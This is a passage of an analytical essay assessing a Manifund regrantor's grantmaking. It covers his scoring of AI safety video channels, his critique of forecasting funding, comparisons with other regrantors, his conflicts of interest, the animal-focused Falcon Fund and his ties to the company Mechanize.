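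The quality weights are even harder to defend. Abramovitch asked about fifty people which AI safety YouTubers they watched, and said everyone named Miles first. Three told him they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos, so he rated Miles's audience highly. But he met around 46 of the fifty at Mox, a San Francisco venue connected with Manifund, and at a local social event. Their answers suggest that people close to AI safety have often watched Miles, but Qa depends on what share of Miles's viewers are, or will become, useful to AI safety, which the survey didn't measure.

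Abramovitch replied that people should put in their own weights, and Trazzi did, raising his YouTube channel from 0.2 to 2.7 and his TikTok from 0.1 to 1. Trazzi had first rated the TikTok's fidelity at 0.9, but halved it after Neel Nanda objected that people scrolling through a feed absorb little. Publishing the formula has the advantage of letting two people find exactly where they disagree, but a tenfold difference in a subjective weight also changes the result tenfold.

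Another commenter compared measuring viewer-minutes to counting bednets handed out instead of malaria cases prevented. Trazzi (2025), in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, tried to measure outcomes more directly. He kept the three quality factors but replaced minutes with views multiplied by the share of viewers who do what the video asks, then added factors for neglectedness and originality. His best example was a video by the small channel Siliconversations that urged people to email their political representatives and produced over 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views. A collaboration between the campaign group ControlAI and the much larger channel Rational Animations had 1.4 million views but, he believed, led to far fewer emails.

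A formula like this gives the highest scores to whatever is easiest to count, but one career change may be worth more than 2,000 emails. It would also give Trazzi's own TikTok clips a score close to zero, because he left out calls to action to avoid losing reach. He acknowledged that counting actions may be short-sighted. In *Why I'm Posting AI Safety Related Clips on TikTok* (2025), he argued that most people need several encounters with AI safety before they do anything about it. He named Alice Blair, who had left MIT to work in the field, as an example of the talent he hoped to reach, but Blair replied that she had never used TikTok.

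Surveys could measure something in between. The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to inform the public about threats to humanity, asks people about AI before and after they see an article or video. On average, 22% changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk and kept the new view. The group estimates that it has persuaded 1.8 million people, but that estimate depends on newspaper circulation figures that its founder thinks may be too high. The 22% is more useful to a donor, because researchers could repeat the survey with any video.

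Even a perfect measure of past results would only partly guide the next grant. Abramovitch said that he was measuring average returns and that a donor needs marginal ones. The two can differ widely. By the end of 2025, AI in Context's first major video had cost about $0.11 per hour watched and its second $0.39, so a donor who had relied on the first would have expected about three and a half times as many viewing hours per dollar as the second delivered. Past results can also understate a channel's value. The host of *Doom Debates*, which ranked near the bottom, argued that most of his show's value lay in the chance that it would grow. Abramovitch preferred to score everyone on past results, because every creator can make a case for future growth. He also left out channels that had failed, as another reader noted, so his averages are a poor guide to the odds for someone starting from nothing.

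Abramovitch called the study a first pass and said it shouldn't cause large shifts in funding. Its ranking is too fragile to justify them. Its broader finding, that good channels get more attention per dollar than advertising, is better supported. Miles's original figure was better than the one for paid promotion even before any weighting, and every correction raised it. In 2026 Manifund recalled marvelling at how cost-effective AI safety videos were, and thinking that TikTok creators should have a training programme like MATS.

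### The case against forecasting

In April 2026 Abramovitch, who is unusually good at forecasting, published *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*. He estimated that EA donors had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, much of it on platforms, tournaments and software, and he could find little sign that it had improved any important decision. By comparison, he wrote, animal welfare groups can point to hundreds of millions of hens out of cages, and the Against Malaria Foundation to about 200,000 lives saved.

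Some donors defend forecasting as hits-based giving. Abramovitch replied that this approach only works if funders stop funding the bets that fail. He thought they kept funding forecasting because it had become part of EA culture, as a game that lets clever people be right when others are wrong.

His total was a rough sum of grants from Open Philanthropy's records. The Swift Centre, one of the groups he listed, told him it had never received millions, and he promised to correct this. Another commenter objected to the comparison with hens and malaria, arguing that most money for forecasting comes from budgets for AI and the long-term future and would never have gone to either cause.

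The longest reply came from Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, which has received tens of millions of dollars by Abramovitch's count. In *Comment on Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop* (2026), he said that the institute had influenced AI companies' safety policies and advised senior US security officials, but that he couldn't publish most of the details. He gave one example that outsiders can partly check. A forecasting tournament's prediction that AI systems would soon master most existing tests helped prompt Open Philanthropy to fund better ones. He thought the fair comparison was with think tanks, whose influence is also diffuse. He also admitted that forecasting had fallen far short of his hopes, and that experts and top forecasters had often underestimated AI progress.

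Abramovitch offered to sign a non-disclosure agreement to see the private evidence. He also asked Rosenberg to estimate how much each changed decision was worth and how much more likely the institute had made it. This was a reasonable request, given that the institute has received so much funding. Rosenberg said his funders do see the confidential cases. Those cases may justify the funders' grants, but they can't reassure people who haven't seen them.

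One commenter did give an example of such a decision. They had used prediction markets on nuclear war to set the threshold for evacuating Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley, and to decide how many emergency supplies to buy. Abramovitch found this interesting but didn't change his mind. He was probably right, since one venue's evacuation plan is a small return on $100 million.

*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress by a group that included experienced forecasters, is a more serious counterexample. To answer the hits-based defence, Abramovitch has to show that forecasting has produced no hits, and several readers thought *AI 2027* was one. When asked, he said his criticism covered it too. He expected its boldest predictions to fail and make AI safety people look foolish. It is too early to score one of them, that in June 2027 most staff at the leading AI company will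 have nothing useful left to contribute. If the scenario proves roughly right, his case against forecasting will look much weaker.

One reader also noticed that his list of visible achievements included AI legislation but no advances in technical AI safety. The same complaint applies to the technical research he had funded. He could cite Bloom's software in its defence, but, like a forecast meant to improve a decision, the software is an intermediate step towards safety.

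### Does he apply this to his own grants?

Abramovitch mostly doesn't measure cost-effectiveness, at least in public. The closest his grant rationales come to a calculation is the tenfold value for money he expected from Kunvar Thaman. In a brief forum comment about large grants, he wrote "I do them", apparently meaning cost-effectiveness analyses, but few of his Manifund grants would count as large.

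Abramovitch has good reason to skip a full analysis of a small grant, since a week of an analyst's time at Trazzi's rate would cost $2,000, a fifth of his median grant. But he has already built a tool for analyzing video grants. His $20,000 grant to a YouTube channel would need to produce 3 million QAVM to reach 150 QAVM per dollar. That is about 450,000 views if the overall quality weight is 2 and viewers watch a third of each ten-minute video. He could work out such a target in a few minutes and publish it with the grant, and anyone could check a year later whether the channel had met it.

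## How do his grants differ from those of regrantors who are AI safety researchers?

Abramovitch's typical grant is about the same size as that of a regrantor who is a researcher. Manifund lists 146 grants in its 2025 cycle, which ran from April 2025 to June 2026. Three of the other regrantors are useful comparisons: Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind; Marius Hobbhahn, who started Apollo Research; and Ryan Kidd of MATS, who doesn't do research himself but trains researchers and meets many of them.

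| Regrantor | Total | Grants | Median grant | Largest grant | Projects another regrantor also funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abramovitch | $99,000 | 8 | $8,750 | $24,110 | 5 of 8 |
| Nanda | $450,000 | 22 | $8,000 | $200,000 | 10 of 20 |
| Kidd | $215,000 | 38 | $5,000 | $20,000 | 16 of 36 |
| Hobbhahn | $83,000 | 10 | $8,500 | $25,000 | 4 of 9 |

Manifund's list omits Abramovitch's $5,000 grant for measuring AI safety content, but the table includes it. Most of the listed amounts are rounded, so the totals are approximate.

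The big difference is Nanda's largest grant, $200,000 to Forethought, a group that studies how the world might get through the arrival of superintelligent AI. That was 44% of what he gave and twice Abramovitch's whole second budget. Without it, Nanda's average grant falls from about $20,000 to $12,000, almost exactly Abramovitch's average. Much of the contrast therefore comes from Nanda having more money to give.

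More surprisingly, Nanda spent only about a quarter of his money on technical research and software, while Abramovitch spent 45%. Much of the rest of Nanda's money went to Forethought, a fellowship for people who blog about AI ($60,000) and advice for philanthropists ($50,000). His smaller grants look more like an interpretability researcher's, with $13,000 going to TransformerLens and $7,000 to support Joseph Bloom's library, SAE Lens.

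Hobbhahn's grants were closer to his own field. Nearly 60% of his money went to technical work, most of it on testing AI models or detecting misbehaviour in them. But his largest grant, $25,000, went to the organisation that runs the forum LessWrong and the Lighthaven venue. He wrote that he had meant to fund individuals who study scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals.

Kidd made many small grants. Eight of his 38 helped people attend or present at conferences, for about $10,500 in total. He also gave $4,000 to the directory of AI safety people that Abramovitch had declined to fund. Abramovitch gave nobody less than $5,000 in this period, which suits his method, since the long call he wants before each grant wouldn't be worthwhile for something like a $600 poster.

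### What a researcher knows

Evan Hubinger had mentored Jesse Hoogland, the leader of the project that became Timaeus, so he knew the project firsthand. Abramovitch couldn't judge the theory, but he knew that other people had already committed a lot of money, because he chose his $10,000 partly to get the project past $125,000. His grant was therefore partly a bet that the earlier donors were right, though he didn't describe it that way.

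Manifund wants regrantors to use private knowledge like Hubinger's. In 2025 it said it was less excited by his grant to MATS itself than by his grants to people he had mentored there, who had less money and were less visible. Nanda has the same advantage, and Manifund credits him with finding grants through his mentoring. One of his grants, for $19,000, went to a project that appears from its title to have come from his own group at MATS.

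A researcher may also know why a project lacks money. When Nanda funded the blogging fellowship, he wrote that there was no "adverse selection" because the existing funding system had overlooked it. A donor should worry much more about a project that several experts have rejected than about one that none have considered, but an outsider can't easily tell which is which. Abramovitch could only guess why the large funders hadn't paid Apollo's whole budget. He wrote that they might have been afraid of starting another organisation that would speed up AI, or might have been saving their money for other things.

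Regrantors who are researchers also seek other people's opinions. Joel Becker, a regrantor who was then at the AI testing group METR, gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a young AI safety group in Sydney. He wrote that his colleagues had heavily influenced his view of the group. Becker can question his colleagues' reasons, while Abramovitch often has to decide whom to believe.

### How much he relies on experts

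Abramovitch cites someone else's endorsement in five of his sixteen grant rationales. Nanda recommended Bloom, and Nanda and Hubinger both endorsed Lawrence Chan. Reviewers in the Nonlinear Network, through which funders shared applications, praised Lisa Thiergart. Peter Wildeford recommended the experiments on presenting EA, and Hobbhahn's support helped persuade Abramovitch to fund the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism.

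Four of these five grants came from the first budget and used 62% of it. The fifth, Tarbell, used 8% of the second. Abramovitch may have grown more confident after Bloom's success, or he may have thought videos need less expert vetting than brain scans. He may also just have cited people less often.

Other regrantors also funded five of the eight projects in Abramovitch's second budget, a somewhat higher share than for the three regrantors he is compared with here. The gap is small, since one fewer shared project would have put him level with Nanda. It widens if you leave out Manifund's own Austin Chen, who often adds a small sum. Without Chen, Nanda's overlap falls to eight projects of twenty, while Abramovitch's stays at five of eight.

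About three quarters of Abramovitch's second budget went to projects that no other regrantor on Manifund's list had yet backed. He was the first regrantor to fund the weapons-knowledge project and CaML, and he gave most of the regrantors' money for them. Kidd then added $10,000 to CaML, a large grant for Kidd. Abramovitch funded the documentary *Making God* after Kidd had, the scam research after Nanda and Tarbell after Hobbhahn. Those three grants totaled $22,500.

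Three of those projects received no money from other regrantors: the progress studies channel, the free speech videos and the study of AI safety content. The first two cost $27,500, more than a quarter of the budget, and have little to do with AI. Nanda, Hobbhahn and Kidd made no grants so clearly outside AI, although some other regrantors did. Gavin Leech, for example, gave $10,000 to an observatory for metascience, the study of how science works. Still, Manifund raises this money for AI safety, and a donor who gave for that purpose could fairly ask why it paid for videos about British speech laws.

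Abramovitch also turned down Michaël Trazzi's TikTok channel about AI, which the experts liked. Nanda gave it about $8,000, Chen $2,000 and Kidd $1,000. Abramovitch said he had noticed the proposal partly because people he respected were donating, but he argued that it cost too much. So he is willing to contradict researchers about price, which he thinks he can judge, even though he defers to some of them about research. His $20,000 grant to the progress studies channel is somewhat at odds with his objection to Trazzi's costs, since it was more than those three regrantors together gave Trazzi. However, he had discussed the progress channel's costs at length with its founder, who drew up the budget, and found them reasonable.

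### Small grants and early ones

In his 2025 review, Richardson gave Manifund's view of what regrantors should fund, picking three favourite grants and three that fitted the programme less well. His favourites were the grant to Timaeus, $37,000 for ChinaTalk, a newsletter that had been running on $35,000 a year, and $9,000 for a survey of AI safety research. In the first of the poorer fits, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave $200,000 to the research group Epoch AI for a confidential project. In the other two, Dan Hendrycks gave $250,000 to a project of his own organisation, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), and Adam Gleave gave $100,000 to SaferAI, a policy group that Richardson feared was growing too fast.

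Chen added four warning signs: a grant of $100,000 or more, a recipient that already has plenty of money, a single regrantor, and a regrantor who is extremely busy. He argued that a regrantor's money adds little in such cases because everyone already knows these organisations are good, but stressed that the grants aren't necessarily bad.

Abramovitch has never given more than $25,000 to one project, so all his grants pass the test of size. They do less well on timing. Apollo already had about $2 million when he gave, and Tarbell was established enough to run a matching campaign, in which one donor promises to match what others give. He disliked the matching campaign and how hard Tarbell was trying to raise money from outside Open Philanthropy, but he gave $7,500 anyway.

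The small grant to Kunvar Thaman, whom Abramovitch expected other funders to overlook, fits Manifund's advice best, but it is also one of the grants with the fewest visible results. Manifund's criteria help regrantors find projects that other funders will miss, but some of those projects are not worth funding.

In 2026 Manifund described six of its best early successes. Abramovitch helped fund three of them (Timaeus, Bloom and Apollo), as many as Hubinger and more than any other regrantor. This is a good record for someone outside the field, but it slightly overstates his contribution. He was a main funder only of Bloom, and supplied a small share of the regrantors' money for Timaeus and 3% of it for Apollo. He deserves some credit for funding Timaeus and Apollo but less for spotting them, since Chen recalled that the regrantors had all thought both were obviously good and had played a "game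 of chicken" over who should pay.

### Conflicts of interest

Researchers' private knowledge usually comes from working with people, so their best grants may also have the most obvious conflicts of interest. Hubinger's support for Hoogland is an example. Hendrycks had a much greater conflict in his $250,000 grant, because he ran CAIS, advised the project and later became editor-in-chief of *AI Frontiers*, the publication it produced.

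Richardson thought this a reasonable use of money but a poor use of regranting. Donors who admire CAIS can give to it directly, and regranting is meant for those who want Hendrycks to find good work elsewhere. Hendrycks objected that *AI Frontiers* was only a couple of weeks old, and said that an earlier grant with similar characteristics would be a fairer example. That grant helped produce a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in AI models, which Manifund now counts among its six successes. A grant can therefore succeed despite a conflict of interest, but the conflict makes the regrantor's enthusiasm weaker evidence that the grant is good.

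The same applies to Abramovitch's $20,000 grant to CaML, where he sits on the board. The grant was far smaller than Hendrycks's, and Abramovitch doesn't run CaML, but it was a fifth of his second budget. It is also the grant where he knew the most about the people and their work, as a regrantor whose main job is AI safety research often would.

### The Falcon Fund

Abramovitch has more of this inside knowledge in animal welfare than in AI safety. By April 2026 he had donated about $1.5 million, over 60% of his lifetime earnings, mostly to animal causes. That month, he and Austin Chen announced a new fund in *Manifund's Falcon Fund* (2026). Abramovitch would run it alone, without a salary, and make grants of $25,000 to $150,000 in under a week.

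The fund covers animal welfare generally but focuses mainly on how advanced AI will affect animals. It aims to fund tests of whether AI models harm animals, and passages on animal welfare that companies could add to the documents that guide their models' behaviour. It also aims to fund a watchdog to track how factory farms use AI, and efforts to make staff at AI companies care about animal welfare.

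The announcement cites Abramovitch's AI safety grants as evidence of his eye for talent. One of its four examples is Thiergart, who went on to lead a technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Her later role supports his opinion of her, but the brain-data project he funded hadn't begun when she last reported on it.

Manifund hoped to raise $2 million by 15 May. How much it has raised is unclear, but there is no sign that it came close. Chen reopened the appeal with a lower minimum so that Abramovitch could make at least one grant. One supporter reported giving $15,000 and another offered about $10,000.

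The first grant, in the summer of 2026, was $20,000, below the fund's advertised range. It went to Sentient Futures, a group concerned with AI and nonhuman welfare, to create training data in which AI systems treat animals well and explain why. Abramovitch thought the data was unlikely to affect models much at that scale, and warned that later training might erase the effect. Manifund's *Animal Welfare Midtraining Data Creation* now describes the money as general support for the residency programme that hosts the work.

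Abramovitch declared no conflict of interest. Jasmine Brazilek of CaML then commented that CaML was also part of the effort. It is unclear whether CaML received any of the money, but he should have mentioned his seat on its board.

Some of the praise for the fund comes from people Abramovitch has supported. Wang Wei, whose organisation he supported, wrote that Abramovitch decides quickly, tells applicants plainly what is weak and doesn't demand "reporting theater". This probably makes things easier for a small charity, but less reporting also leaves outsiders with less evidence of what his grants achieved.

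### Mechanize

The announcement also said that Abramovitch had nudged his friend Ege Erdil to start Mechanize and offered the company its first investment. Mechanize sells simulated workplaces to AI companies for training AI agents, and it aims to automate all human work as soon as possible. Its launch statement, which the blogger thezvi quoted in *You Better Mechanize*, lists Abramovitch among the investors. By 2026 he was working at Mechanize as a statistician.

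Michael Dickens objected that Mechanize doesn't belong in an AI safety track record because it denies that AI misalignment is a concern. Abramovitch said he wouldn't have included it, but Chen had insisted. He also denied nudging Erdil, who was starting the company anyway. Chen took responsibility for any errors and said Abramovitch had mainly contributed by persuading the founders not to set up a non-profit. Chen considered Mechanize good or at least neutral for the world, partly because he thinks most companies are.

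Abramovitch defended the investment by arguing that Mechanize had no trouble raising money, so his investment only replaced part of someone else's. He said the investment had also done well, which let him give more to animal welfare, where he had donated about $450,000 in five months. He added that anyone who accepts investing in AI companies should accept investing in their supplier. One reader replied that they had turned down chances to invest in AI companies for this reason.

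The first argument is fairly strong, but it applies to his charitable grants as well. If other investors would have funded Mechanize, then other donors would have funded Apollo too. The second argument should appeal to people who care mainly about animals, but much less to someone who thinks that faster AI progress could kill everyone, because more money for shrimp doesn't reduce that risk.

Neither argument covers his job, since an employer can't replace a good statistician as easily as it can replace money. Abramovitch has said that he considers his work at Mechanize very important for AI safety but can't say much about it. Nobody outside the company can check this, and Manifund's conflict-of-interest question doesn't help, because it covers only a regrantor's ties to the recipient. Nanda and Hubinger also work for companies that build advanced AI, but they do safety research there and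 publish much of it, so donors can judge whether it helps.
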